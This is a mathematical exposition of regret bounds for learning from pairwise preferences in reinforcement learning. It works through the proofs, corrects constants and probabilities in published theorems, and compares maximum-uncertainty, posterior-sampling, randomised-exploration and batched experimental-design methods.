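In the definition of $\Pi_t$, the inner product is the estimated lead of $\pi$ over $\pi'$, and the other term is a margin of error. A policy drops out once some rival leads it by more than the margin. The proof determines how large the width $\gamma_t$ has to be. (The published pseudocode also lists a learning rate and an exploration length as inputs, but no step uses them.)

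Suppose a kitchen robot has two features, dishes washed and floor swept, and the learner knows the weight of the first more precisely. With $\gamma_t = 1$ and $\bar V_t = \mathrm{diag}(100, 4)$, the margin is 0.1 per unit of dishes and 0.5 per unit of sweeping. The estimate is $w_t^L = (1, 0.2)$, and there are four policies:

| Policy | Average features | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
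| B | (0.8, 1) | 1.00 |
| C | (0.95, 0.3) | 1.01 |
| D | (0.3, 0) | 0.30 |

D's estimated score is 0.7 below A's, with a margin of 0.07, so the learner eliminates D. The scores of A, B and C are too close to rule any of them out. In the uncertainty norm, A and B differ by 0.50, B and C by 0.35, and A and C by 0.15. The learner runs A and B because they differ most, even though C has the highest estimated score. The judge's choice will mostly provide evidence about the weight of sweeping, which is the most uncertain weight.

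This is easy with four policies but not with trillions, because step 2 compares each policy with every other and step 3 maximises a convex function, which is hard in general. The theorem assumes that the learner can do both steps exactly.

### From one round's regret to the total

Suppose that in every round

$$\|w^* - w_t^L\|_{\bar V_t} \le \gamma_t. \tag{1}$$

A later step shows which $\gamma_t$ makes this true with high probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimated lead of one policy over another then differs from the true lead by at most the margin:

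$$\big|\langle \phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi'),\, w^*-w_t^L\rangle\big| \le \gamma_t\,\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}. \tag{2}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ therefore always stays in $\Pi_t$. Its true lead over any other policy is at least zero, so by (2) its estimated lead plus the margin is also at least zero, which is the condition for belonging to $\Pi_t$.

Next, take either of the two policies played, $\pi_t^i$. Its gap to the best policy satisfies

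$$\begin{aligned}
\langle \phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\pi_t^i), w^*\rangle &\le \langle \phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\pi_t^i), w_t^L\rangle + \gamma_t\|\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\pi_t^i)\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}} \\
&\le 2\gamma_t\|\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\pi_t^i)\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}} \\
&\le 2\gamma_t\|\bar x_t\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is (2). The second holds because $\pi_t^i$ is in $\Pi_t$, so $\pi^*$ leads it by at most the margin. The third holds because $\pi^*$ and $\pi_t^i$ are both in $\Pi_t$, and the learner chose the pair in $\Pi_t$ that differs most. The round's regret is the average of the two gaps, so it is at most $2\gamma_t\|\bar x_t\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}$.

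This inequality is why the learner plays the most uncertain pair. A round can have large regret only if the two policies differ in a direction the learner has rarely explored, and playing them adds to $\bar V_t$ in that direction.

The third line still works if the learner finds only an approximate maximum. If the uncertainty of the played pair is within a factor $C_1$ of the largest, the bound grows by the factor $C_1$. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses this slack to correct a hand-written reward function. Its learner compares the policy that is optimal for the current reward with a fixed reference policy whenever both are in $\Pi_t$ and the pair's uncertainty is within the factor $C_1$ of the largest. Otherwise it plays the most uncertain pair. The regret bound does not cover the paper's experiments,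 which skip $\Pi_t$ because computing it is intractable for the non-linear rewards they learn.

### The determinant lemma

Since $\gamma_t$ never decreases, the total regret is at most $2\gamma_T\sum_t \|\bar x_t\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}$. If the squares of $T$ numbers add up to at most $M$, the numbers add up to at most $\sqrt{TM}$, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. We still need to bound $\sum_t u_t$, where $u_t = \|\bar x_t\|^2_{\bar V_t^{-1}}$.

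The determinant lemma, also known as the elliptical potential lemma, does this by tracking the determinant of $\bar V_t$. Adding $\bar x_t\bar x_t^\top$ to the matrix multiplies its determinant by exactly $1+u_t$. After $T$ rounds, therefore,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \log(1+u_t) = \log\frac{\det \bar V_{T+1}}{\det \bar V_1}.$$

Each $\bar x_t$ has length at most $2B$, so the eigenvalues of $\bar V_{T+1}$ add up to at most $d\kappa\lambda + 4B^2T$. For a given sum, their product, which is the determinant, is largest when they are all equal. Since $\det \bar V_1 = (\kappa\lambda)^d$, the right-hand side is at most $d\log\big(1+4B^2T/(\kappa\lambda d)\big)$.

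The last step replaces $\log(1+u_t)$ by $u_t$. For $u$ between 0 and 1, $u \le 2\log(1+u)$. The largest possible $u_t$ is $4B^2/(\kappa\lambda)$, so the condition $\kappa\lambda \ge 4B^2$ is enough, and

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \|\bar x_t\|^2_{\bar V_t^{-1}} \le 2d\log\Big(1+\frac{4B^2T}{\kappa\lambda d}\Big). \tag{3}$$

(The inequality $u\le 2\log(1+u)$ in fact holds up to $u \approx 2.5$, so $\kappa\lambda \ge 1.6B^2$ would do.)

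The lemma is easy to check with a single feature. If every difference has length $2B$ and $\kappa\lambda = 4B^2$, then $\bar V_t = 4B^2t$ and $u_t = 1/t$. After 10,000 rounds, the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots$ reaches 9.8, which is below the lemma's bound of 18.4.

Combining the steps gives

$$R_T^{\text{scr}} \le 2\gamma_T\sqrt{2Td\log\Big(1+\frac{4B^2T}{\kappa\lambda d}\Big)}. \tag{4}$$

The $d\sqrt T$ rate contains two factors of $\sqrt d$. One comes from the $d$ under the square root, and the other comes from the width $\gamma_T$, because the confidence set has to allow for noise in $d$ directions.

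### From trajectories to policies

Inequality (1) still needs a proof. The confidence set bounds the estimate's error in the norm of $V_t$, which uses the trajectories shown to the judge, whereas (1) uses $\bar V_t$ and the policy averages. If $\bar V_t$ were much larger than $V_t$ in some direction, the algorithm would underestimate the error in that direction.

On average, $V_t$ grows at least as fast as $\bar V_t$. Suppose one policy breaks a plate in half of its episodes and the other never does. In the breakage direction, each round adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to $\bar V_t$ and either 1 or 0 to $V_t$, for an average of 0.5. Over ten rounds, $\bar V_t$ grows by 2.5, and $V_t$ grows by less only if there are at most two breakages, which happens in about one run in 18. After a hundred rounds, the probability that $V_t$ has grown less than $\bar V_t$ is below one in a million.

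To make this precise for every direction at once, Pacchiano and colleagues argue as follows.

1. Fix a direction $v$ of length 1. The quantity $\langle v, x_\ell\rangle^2$ lies between 0 and $4B^2$, so its variance is at most $4B^2$ times its mean. A concentration inequality of Bartlett and colleagues then shows that the sum of the expected values is at most twice the observed sum plus $68B^2\log(1/\delta)$.
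2. Apply this to a grid of at most $(1+2T)^d$ directions, fine enough that every direction is close to a grid point. The logarithm of the number of grid points introduces a factor of $d$.
3. The square of a mean is at most the mean of the square, so $\bar x_\ell\bar x_\ell^\top$ is no larger in any direction than the expected value of $x_\ell x_\ell^\top$.

Write $M \preceq N$ if $v^\top M v \le v^\top N v$ for every $v$. For $\delta \le 1/e$, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta\log_2 T$, in every round up to $T$,

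$$\bar V_t \preceq 2V_t + 84B^2 d\log\Big(\frac{T(1+2T)}{\delta}\Big) I.$$

The error $w^* - w_t^L$ has length at most $2W$, because neither vector is longer than $W$. Its norm under $V_t$ is at most $2\kappa\beta_t(\delta)$ whenever the confidence set contains $w^*$. Substituting both and taking the square root gives

$$\|w^*-w_t^L\|_{\bar V_t} \le 4\kappa\beta_t(\delta) + \alpha, \qquad \alpha = 20BW\sqrt{d\log\frac{T(1+2T)}{\delta}}. \tag{5}$$

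The factor 4 is $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$ rounded up. The new term $\alpha$ comes from passing from trajectories to policies, and it can be large. In the earlier example with 20 features and 10,000 comparisons, $\alpha$ is about 420, compared with 300 for the confidence set's radius $2\kappa\beta_t$.

### The theorem

Let the judge follow the Bradley–Terry model with linear scores, let the learner know the dynamics, and let no trajectory's feature vector be longer than $B$ and $w^*$ no longer than $W$. Take $\delta \le 1/e$ and $\lambda \ge 4B^2/\kappa$, with $\kappa$ covering feature differences of length up to $2B$, and run the algorithm with width $\gamma_t = 4\kappa\beta_t(\delta)+\alpha$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta(1+\log_2 T)$,

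$$R_T^{\text{scr}} \le \big(8\kappa\beta_T(\delta) + 2\alpha\big)\sqrt{2Td\log\Big(1+\frac{4B^2T}{\kappa\lambda d}\Big)}.$$

This is (4) with the width from (5). With $\lambda = 4B^2/\kappa$, the logarithm simplifies to $\log(1+T/d)$.

The published Theorem 1 differs in several places. It assumes $\lambda \ge B/\kappa$ and states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_T^{\text{scr}} \le \big(4\kappa\beta_T(\delta) + 2\alpha\big)\sqrt{2Td\log\Big(1+\frac{TB}{\kappa d}\Big)}.$$

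Someone who wants to use the published bound has to make these changes:

| | As published | What the proof supports | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors in the definition of $\kappa$ | length up to $B$ | length up to $2B$ | roughly squares $\kappa$ |
| Regulariser | $\lambda \ge B/\kappa$ | $\lambda \ge 4B^2/\kappa$ | constants |
| Width of the algorithm | $2\kappa\beta_t+\alpha$ | $4\kappa\beta_t+\alpha$ | at most a factor of 2 |
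| Final logarithm | $\log(1+TB/(\kappa d))$ | $\log(1+4B^2T/(\kappa\lambda d))$ | logarithm only |
| Probability | $1-\delta$ | $1-\delta(1+\log_2T)$ | logarithm only |

None of these changes affects the rate $d\sqrt T$. The conference version by Pacchiano and colleagues has the same definition of $\kappa$, the same condition on $\lambda$ and the same width.

### What each correction changes

Only the first row of the table involves more than a constant or a logarithm. It is the correction from the previous section, which raises $\kappa$ from 150 to 22,000 at $BW=5$. This increase is still a constant factor if $B$ and $W$ are fixed, but it can make the bound too loose to be useful in practice.

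A change of units shows the problem with the regulariser. If we multiply every feature by 10 and divide every weight by 10, the scores stay the same, and the learner gets an equivalent estimate as long as we also multiply $\lambda$ by 100. A correct condition should therefore hold after the change exactly when it held before. The condition $\kappa\lambda\ge4B^2$ passes this test because both sides grow 100-fold. The condition $\kappa\lambda \ge B$ fails because its right side grows only tenfold.

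Substituting numbers shows that the published lemma is false as well as oddly scaled. It says that for vectors of length at most $B$ and a regulariser of at least $B$, the sum in (3) is at most $2d\log(1+TB/d)$. With one feature, one round, and both the vector's length and the regulariser equal to 10, the sum is $10^2/10 = 10$, but the lemma allows only $2\log 11 \approx 4.8$. (The proof also has a line claiming $u\le\log(1+u)$, which is false for every positive $u$. The missing factor of 2 is back in the next line, so this is only a misprint.)

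Correcting $\lambda$ has little effect on the bound. At the smallest allowed value, the regularisation term $\kappa\sqrt\lambda\,W$ becomes $2BW\sqrt\kappa$, which is usually small compared with the noise term in $\kappa\beta_T$, which is of order $\kappa\sqrt d$.

Pacchiano and colleagues define $\Pi_t$ with the width $2\kappa\beta_t+\alpha$, but their proof that the best policy $\pi^*$ stays in $\Pi_t$ uses $4\kappa\beta_t+\alpha$. This difference matters more to someone implementing the algorithm than to someone reading the bound. With the smaller width, the proof does not rule out that the learner discards $\pi^*$, after which its regret could keep growing in proportion to $T$. This is unlikely in practice because the constants in both $\beta_t$ and $\alpha$ are generous, but the guarantee needs the larger width, which changes $4\kappa\beta_T$ in the regret bound to $8\kappa\beta_T$.

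The published proof substantially understates the probability that its bound fails, because it assumes only that the confidence set contains $w^*$ but also uses (5), which can fail separately. With $\delta=0.05$ and $T=10{,}000$, the total failure probability is up to $0.05\times14.3 = 0.71$, so the bound is guaranteed to hold with probability only 29%, not 95%. To get back to 95%, the learner has to run the algorithm with $\delta = 0.0035$. This loosens the bound only slightly, since it raises $\log(1/\delta)$ from 3.0 to 5.7.

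### Two misleading summaries

Remark 2 of the same paper simplifies Theorem 1 to

$$R_T = O\Big(\big(W\sqrt{\kappa B}+WB\big)\,d\,\log\big(TB/(\kappa\delta)\big)\sqrt T\Big).$$

The $W\sqrt{\kappa B}$ term comes from the regularisation term in $\beta_T$, and the $WB$ term comes from $\alpha$. The noise term in $\beta_T$ is missing. It is of order $\sqrt d$, and Theorem 1 multiplies it by $\kappa\sqrt{dT}$, so it contributes a term of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$, which is the largest in the bound when $BW$ is large. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep this term in their restatement of the theorem.

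Choosing a larger $\lambda$, as the remark suggests, does not remove the term. $\lambda$ would have to grow in proportion to $T$ to make the noise term small, and the regularisation term would then make the whole bound linear in $T$.

The missing term doesn't change the rate in $d$ and $T$, and $\kappa$ is explicitly treated as a constant in the remark. But the formula includes $\sqrt\kappa$, which a reader would take to be the true dependence on $\kappa$. At $BW=5$, with $\lambda = 4B^2/\kappa$, the terms in the remark have a combined factor of $BW\sqrt\kappa+BW\approx750$, while the missing term has a factor of 22,000. Faury and colleagues proved a bound of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ for logistic bandits, but they needed a sharper confidence set than the one used here.

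The abstract gives the bound as $\tilde O(SHd\log(T/\delta)\sqrt T)$, where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the limit on the length of the reward vector, written $W$ in most of the paper, and not the number of states, which the abstract writes as $|\mathcal S|$. Faury and colleagues use $S$ for this limit, and it also appears in the definition of $\kappa$ and in several proofs. The horizon $H$ replaces $B$ because, if a trajectory's features are a sum over $H$ steps and each step contributes a vector of length at most $B'$, then $B$ is at most $B'H$. The known-dynamics bound has no other dependence on the horizon. The abstract also leaves out $\kappa$.

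### A proof without the extra term

The term $\alpha$ arises because the algorithm measures uncertainty with $\bar V_t$. It disappears if the learner uses $V_t$ both to define $\Pi_t$ and to choose the pair. The confidence set then directly gives a width of $2\kappa\beta_t$, and the earlier argument bounds the regret in round $t$ by $4\kappa\beta_t\|\bar x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$.

The determinant lemma applies to $z_t = \|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}$ but not directly to the norms of $\bar x_t$, because $V_t$ grows by $x_tx_t^\top$ and not by $\bar x_t\bar x_t^\top$. Since the square of a mean is at most the mean of the square, $\|\bar x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}$ is at most $\mathbb E_t z_t$, the expected value of $z_t$ given the past. The remaining step is to compare the sum of these expectations with the sum of the $z_t$.

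Under the condition $\kappa\lambda\ge4B^2$, every $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1. On that interval $e^{-z}\le 1-(1-1/e)z$, so $\mathbb E_t e^{-z_t} \le e^{-(1-1/e)\mathbb E_t z_t}$. The process

$$\exp\Big((1-1/e)\sum_{t}\mathbb E_t z_t - \sum_t z_t\Big)$$

therefore starts at 1 and never increases in expectation. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to all rounds at once, it stays below $1/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $1-1/e$ gives

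$$\sum_{t=1}^T\|\bar x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}} \le 1.6\Big(2d\log\Big(1+\frac{4B^2T}{\kappa\lambda d}\Big)+\log\frac1\delta\Big).$$

With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the regret is then at most

$$4\kappa\beta_T(\delta)\sqrt{1.6\,T\Big(2d\log\Big(1+\frac{4B^2T}{\kappa\lambda d}\Big)+\log\frac1\delta\Big)}.$$

This bound doesn't require a grid of directions or a second matrix. In the example with 20 features and 10,000 comparisons, it is about 2.7 times smaller than the corrected theorem's bound. It still contains the full factor $\kappa$ from the confidence set.

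The argument also fills a gap in the paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. They use $V_t$ to define both $\Pi_t$ and the uncertainty of a pair, but then apply the determinant lemma to policy averages as if $V_t$ were a sum over those averages. With the comparison above, their bound holds up to constants, provided they also replace the condition $\lambda\ge B/\kappa$, which they took from the original. The width $2\kappa\beta_t+\alpha$, which they also took from the original, is larger than necessary with $V_t$.

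### When the learner does not know the dynamics

If the learner does not know how actions change states, it cannot compute $\phi(\pi)$ exactly. Pacchiano and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case for environments with finite numbers of states $|\mathcal S|$ and actions $|\mathcal A|$. The learner counts how often it has taken each action in each state and which states followed, estimates the dynamics from these counts, and computes $\phi(\pi)$ under that estimate.

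To account for errors in this estimate, the learner gives every state–action pair a bonus. After $N$ visits to a pair, its bonus is proportional to $BW\sqrt{U/N}$, up to a cap, where $U$ depends on how many estimates must be accurate at once. A policy's total bonus is the expected sum of bonuses over an episode. The learner adds these totals to the margin in $\Pi_t$ so that the best policy stays in the set. It also adds them to the quantity it maximises, so it tries policies that visit unfamiliar parts of the environment as well as policies that differ in unfamiliar features.

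Their Theorem 2 states that with probability at least $1-15\delta$, for all $T$ at once,

$$R_T^{\text{scr}} \le \tilde O\Big(\kappa d\sqrt T + H^2\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,dT} + H^{3/2}|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,dT}\Big).$$

The term $\kappa d\sqrt T$ is the cost of learning the reward, as before. The other two are the cost of learning the dynamics, and in the full version of the theorem both have an additional factor of $BW$. Their parts have the following origins:

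- The errors in the dynamics widen the margin by the square root of the sum of their squares. For one state–action pair, the squared errors $1/N$ add up to only about $\log N$, so over all pairs the sum is of order $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$. The wider margin then multiplies the $\sqrt{dT}$ from the determinant lemma, which gives $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,dT}$.
- The learner computes bonuses under its estimated dynamics, but it collects data under the true ones. Converting between the two costs a factor of $H$, because the bonuses in one episode can add up to $H$ times the largest bonus. Squaring a sum over $H$ steps costs another $\sqrt H$.
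- The factor $\sqrt U$ contributes the remaining $\sqrt H$ in one term and $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$ in the other. The score may depend on the whole episode, so the estimate must be accurate after every possible history. There are up to $(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)^H$ of these, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to $H$. The estimate must also be accurate for all policies at once, which adds a term proportional to $|\mathcal S|$.

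With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 20 features and $BW=1$, the reward term is $190\sqrt T$ and each of the other two is about $2{,}800\sqrt T$, ignoring constants and logarithms, so most of the bound comes from learning the dynamics. At $BW=5$ the reward term dominates, at about $440{,}000\sqrt T$, while the other two are about $14{,}000\sqrt T$ each.

The abstract again gives a smaller bound than Theorem 2, $\tilde O\big((\sqrt d+H^2+|\mathcal S|)\sqrt{dT}+\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|TH}\big)$, but the proof supports only the theorem's bound. The abstract's $H^2$ term is missing a factor of $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}$, and its $|\mathcal S|$ term is missing a factor of $H^{3/2}\sqrt{|\mathcal A|}$. In the example with $BW=1$, the abstract's bound is about $530\sqrt T$ and the theorem's is $5{,}800\sqrt T$.

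Even the larger bound requires two repairs. Parts of the proof count only the $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|}$ deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone, but the regret compares the learner with all history-dependent policies, which are far more numerous. The proof also needs accuracy for a grid of reward vectors. The logarithm of the grid's size is proportional to $d$, which adds a term to $U$ that Theorem 2 omits and that matters once $d$ is larger than both $H$ and $|\mathcal S|$. A standard bound on the total difference between the estimated and true next-state probabilities, which is of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$, fixes both problems because it covers every policy and reward vector at once. This bound introduces a factor of $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$, which the last term of the theorem already includes.

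## Other rules for choosing comparisons and what they cost

Searching for the most uncertain pair of policies is rarely feasible, even when the learner knows the dynamics. Finding the best policy for one given reward vector is much easier. If the features add up over the steps of an episode, the learner can use dynamic programming, which finds the best action in every state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the start. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this takes about 4,000 multiplications, even though there are $4^{100}$ ways to assign an action to every state at every step.

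Dynamic programming works when a score is a sum over steps, but the uncertainty norm is not such a sum. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) explain in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that maximising this norm is a convex maximisation problem, which is NP-hard in general. There is therefore probably no algorithm that solves all such problems quickly.

The learner can approximate the search over pairs with little computation. For each eigenvector of $\bar V_t$, it can plan for the two policies whose average features extend furthest along that eigenvector, one in each direction. The most uncertain of these $d$ pairs has uncertainty within a factor $\sqrt d$ of the maximum over all pairs. But the rule also requires both policies to belong to $\Pi_t$, the set of policies that could still be optimal, and planning for one direction at a time does not ensure this.

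Most of the alternatives plan for a single reward vector and accept a larger bound. They need features that add up over steps. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, note that it is unclear how to plan efficiently for rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, even in small finite environments. (The kitchen robot's breakage feature is an easy exception. Adding "has already broken something" to the state turns it into a sum.)

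### Why the usual bandit proof breaks

In an ordinary linear bandit, the learner pays regret on the option it plays and learns about that same option's features. The proof bounds each round's regret by the option's uncertainty norm, and the determinant lemma bounds the sum. With preferences, the learner pays for both policies but learns only from their difference, so, as Novoseller and colleagues show, copying the bandit proof would require a bound on

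$$\sum_{t=1}^T \Big(\|\phi(\tau_t^1)\|^2_{M_t^{-1}} + \|\phi(\tau_t^2)\|^2_{M_t^{-1}}\Big), \qquad M_t = \lambda I + \sum_{\ell=1}^{t-1} x_\ell x_\ell^\top,$$

and this sum can grow in proportion to $T$.

The counterexample is an environment without randomness. A learner with sublinear regret must play the best policy in both slots more and more often. When it does, both runs produce the same trajectory, so $x_t = 0$ and the matrix stops growing while the sum keeps growing.

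The smallest case has one step and two actions, with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Take $\lambda = 1$. After $n$ comparisons between different actions, the squared norm of either feature vector is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{1+2n}$. This is always above one half, so the sum is at least 10,000 after 10,000 rounds, and the resulting regret bound is linear in $T$. The corresponding sum for the differences $x_t$ is at most 11.2, even if the learner compares different actions every time.

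(The published argument skips a step, because a matrix that grows more and more slowly can still grow without limit. The conclusion holds in their setting for another reason. Their features count visits to state–action pairs, so every trajectory's features add up to $H$ and every difference adds up to 0. The matrix therefore never grows along the all-ones vector, and each term of the sum is at least $H^2/(\lambda d)$.)

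This obstructs one proof technique but doesn't make learning harder. The direction that comparisons cannot detect has no effect on regret, so a proof that only compares policies with each other can ignore it. Pacchiano and colleagues do this by bounding each policy's gap with the difference between two candidates.

### Posterior sampling

Dueling posterior sampling, the method of Novoseller and colleagues, compares the best policies for two sampled reward vectors. It draws the vectors from a Gaussian centred on a ridge-regression estimate, with covariance proportional to $M_t^{-1}$. The Gaussian is wide in directions that past comparisons have not covered, so the two policies tend to differ there. As data accumulate, both converge to the best policy. Each round requires two runs of dynamic programming.

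Their proof replaces the determinant lemma with an information ratio. Let $\Delta_t$ be the expected gap of one of the two policies, and $I_t$ the information that round $t$ is expected to reveal about which policy is optimal. If $\Delta_t^2 \le \Gamma I_t$ in every round, then by Cauchy–Schwarz

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \Delta_t \le \sum_{t=1}^T \sqrt{\Gamma I_t} \le \sqrt{\Gamma\, T \sum_{t=1}^T I_t} \le \sqrt{\Gamma E T},$$

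where $E$ is the entropy of the optimal policy under the learner's prior beliefs. The last step holds because the learner cannot gain more information than it initially lacked. Novoseller and colleagues show that $\Gamma \le d/2$, with one feature per state–action pair. There are $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|H}$ deterministic policies, so $E \le |\mathcal S| H \log|\mathcal A|$. In the environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound is $53\sqrt T$.

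This bound requires a linear link function, in addition to known dynamics and a fixed opponent distribution. With the scores suitably scaled, a policy's probability of winning is one half plus the difference between its score and its opponent's. Replacing a policy with the best one therefore raises the probability of winning by exactly the gap between their scores, whoever the opponent is. Under Bradley–Terry, the increase also depends on the opponent's score.

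The linear link also removes $\kappa$, but it makes the bound larger in another way. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so if scores can differ by $2BW$, the link's slope is at most $1/(4BW)$. In the original score units, the bound is therefore at least $4BW$ times larger. This is still far milder than exponential growth in $BW$, but it requires a different assumption about how the judge chooses.

Wu and Sun later gave a finite-time analysis of a Thompson-sampling (posterior-sampling) algorithm that covers Bradley–Terry. The algorithm draws one reward from the posterior and compares the resulting policy with the one from the previous round. For linear rewards and known dynamics, their general theorem gives an average regret of order $\kappa d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. The average is again over the prior, so the regret for a particular $w^*$ could be much higher. The posterior takes the most computation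 because it has no closed form under Bradley–Terry. They suggest approximating it by bootstrapping, which fits models to resampled data.

### Adding noise to the estimate

Wu and Sun also give an algorithm whose guarantee holds for every $w^*$, without a prior. It applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which both the rewards and the next-state probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of each state–action pair. The learner does not need to know the dynamics. In each round it:

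1. fits the reward vector by maximum likelihood and adds Gaussian noise, with the most noise in the least explored directions;
2. works backwards through the steps, estimating future reward by least squares and adding noise to these estimates too;
3. substitutes the largest possible future reward wherever it has too little data for a sensible estimate;
4. compares the resulting policy with the previous round's policy.

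Using the previous policy as the opponent adds almost nothing to the regret bound. Each policy serves once as the newcomer and once as the opponent, so a bound on the newcomers' regret covers both roles. The opponent is also independent of the current round's noise, which the proof requires.

If the learner asks for a preference in every round, the regret is at most

$$\tilde O\big(\gamma d^3 H^{5/2}\sqrt T + \gamma^3 d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\big), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\kappa + W^2},$$

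with features scaled so that $B = 1$. All steps take polynomial time under Bradley–Terry. But with 20 features, 10 steps, $W = 1$ and $\kappa = 9.5$, the second term is about $10^{18}$, more than any learner could lose in $10^{17}$ rounds. The theorem establishes that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the $\sqrt T$ rate, but the number it gives is useless in practice. Part of the cost comes from learning the dynamics.

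The algorithm can also skip comparisons. Before asking the judge, it estimates how much the two trajectories' score difference would vary, on average, between two independently perturbed reward vectors. It asks only if this average exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = T^{-\beta}$, for $\beta$ up to one half, regret grows as $T^{1-\beta}$ and the number of questions as $T^{2\beta}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring all other factors, $\beta = 1/4$ means 1,000 questions and a regret of about 32,000, whereas asking every time reduces the regret to 1,000. A lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues shows that no algorithm can improve this trade-off's dependence on $T$.

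### Randomised exploration and experimental design

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues add noise only to the reward vector and leave planning to any algorithm that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy for a given reward. They again compare each policy with the previous one, and their regret bound is of order $\sqrt\kappa\, d^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

The proof starts from $\Delta_t(w) = \max_\pi \langle \phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi_t^2), w\rangle$, the largest lead that any policy would have over the opponent if the reward vector were $w$. Let $\tilde w_t$ be the perturbed vector, and $\pi_t^1$ the best policy for it. The gap of $\pi_t^1$ is then exactly

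$$\big[\Delta_t(w^*) - \Delta_t(\tilde w_t)\big] + \langle \phi(\pi_t^1) - \phi(\pi_t^2),\, \tilde w_t - w^*\rangle.$$

Both terms involve only differences from the opponent, so the counterexample above does not apply. Cauchy–Schwarz and the determinant lemma bound the inner product.

The bracket is at most zero if $\tilde w_t$ is optimistic, meaning that it gives some policy at least as large a lead over the opponent as the best policy actually has. An optimistic algorithm would search for such a vector, but here the noise produces one often enough. $\Delta_t$ is convex, so its maximum over the confidence ellipsoid is at some boundary point, and $\Delta_t$ is at least that large everywhere beyond the tangent plane at that point. A Gaussian sample lands beyond the plane with probability 16%. To cover the rounds in which the sample is not optimistic, the proof divides by a looser figure of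 8.6%, which multiplies the main term by almost 12.

The randomness also increases the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$. The noise is as wide as the confidence set in every direction at once, so in $d$ dimensions the perturbed vector is typically $\sqrt d$ times as far from the estimate as the set's boundary is.

The improvement from $\kappa$ to $\sqrt\kappa$ comes from a confidence set based on the likelihood itself, not from sampling. The log-likelihood of $w^*$ is unlikely to be far below the maximum, and the log-likelihood's curvature is at least $1/\kappa$ times that of the data matrix, so the squared error is at most of order $\kappa d$. In the running example with 20 features and 10,000 comparisons, the radius is about 58, compared with 300 for the earlier set. The figure of 58 includes a factor of 2 under the square root that is missing from the Taylor expansion in the published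 proof. The maximum-uncertainty rule could use the same set, which would reduce its bound to order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$.

Their regret does not count any episodes the planner runs. This is harmless when the dynamics are known, because the planner can simulate those episodes. A learner that has to discover the dynamics by acting could lose far more reward in the planner's episodes than in the $T$ comparisons.

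A second version of the algorithm reduces the judge's work. The learner can calculate how much a comparison would add to the data matrix before requesting it, because it already knows the features of both trajectories. It collects pairs until together they would multiply the matrix's determinant by more than $1+C$. Then it chooses which pairs to submit, receives all the answers at once and refits the reward.

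The algorithm chooses pairs by D-optimal design, a statistical method that maximises the determinant of the data matrix and so minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. Adding a pair to the current data matrix $V$ multiplies its determinant by $1 + \|x\|^2_{V^{-1}}$, so the algorithm greedily picks the pair with the largest uncertainty norm at each step. This is the maximum-uncertainty criterion again, applied to a finite list of recorded trajectories instead of all policies. The algorithm stops once the chosen pairs add as much to the determinant as the whole list would have.

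The regret bound grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{1+C}$, up to constants. With 20 features, $C = 1$, $B = 1$ and $\lambda = 4$, 10,000 rounds require at most about 180 batches. The count can be up to 1.6 times higher if the greedy choice falls short of its target; the published proof reverses an inequality in this case. A lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues shows that the judge still has to answer on the order of $T$ questions in the worst case.

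Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on balancing a pole on a simulated cart, with preferences generated from the task's built-in reward. All versions performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. They used at most 150 comparisons, while ordinary reinforcement learning used 4.9 million reward evaluations. The version with experimental design needed the fewest comparisons and performed best. Thirty rounds took under three minutes on one graphics card. The noise level was set by a simple formula, roughly $\log t$, rather than the theorem's radius, so the experiment shows that the method is practical but doesn't test the bound.

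### Comparing with a fixed reference policy

A learner can also use the same opponent in every round, as Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) do. Each answer then indicates how much better a new trajectory is than a typical trajectory of the reference policy, which makes the problem resemble ordinary reinforcement learning. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues report that this method needs on the order of $\kappa^2d^3/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, while their own pure-exploration variant needs $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$.

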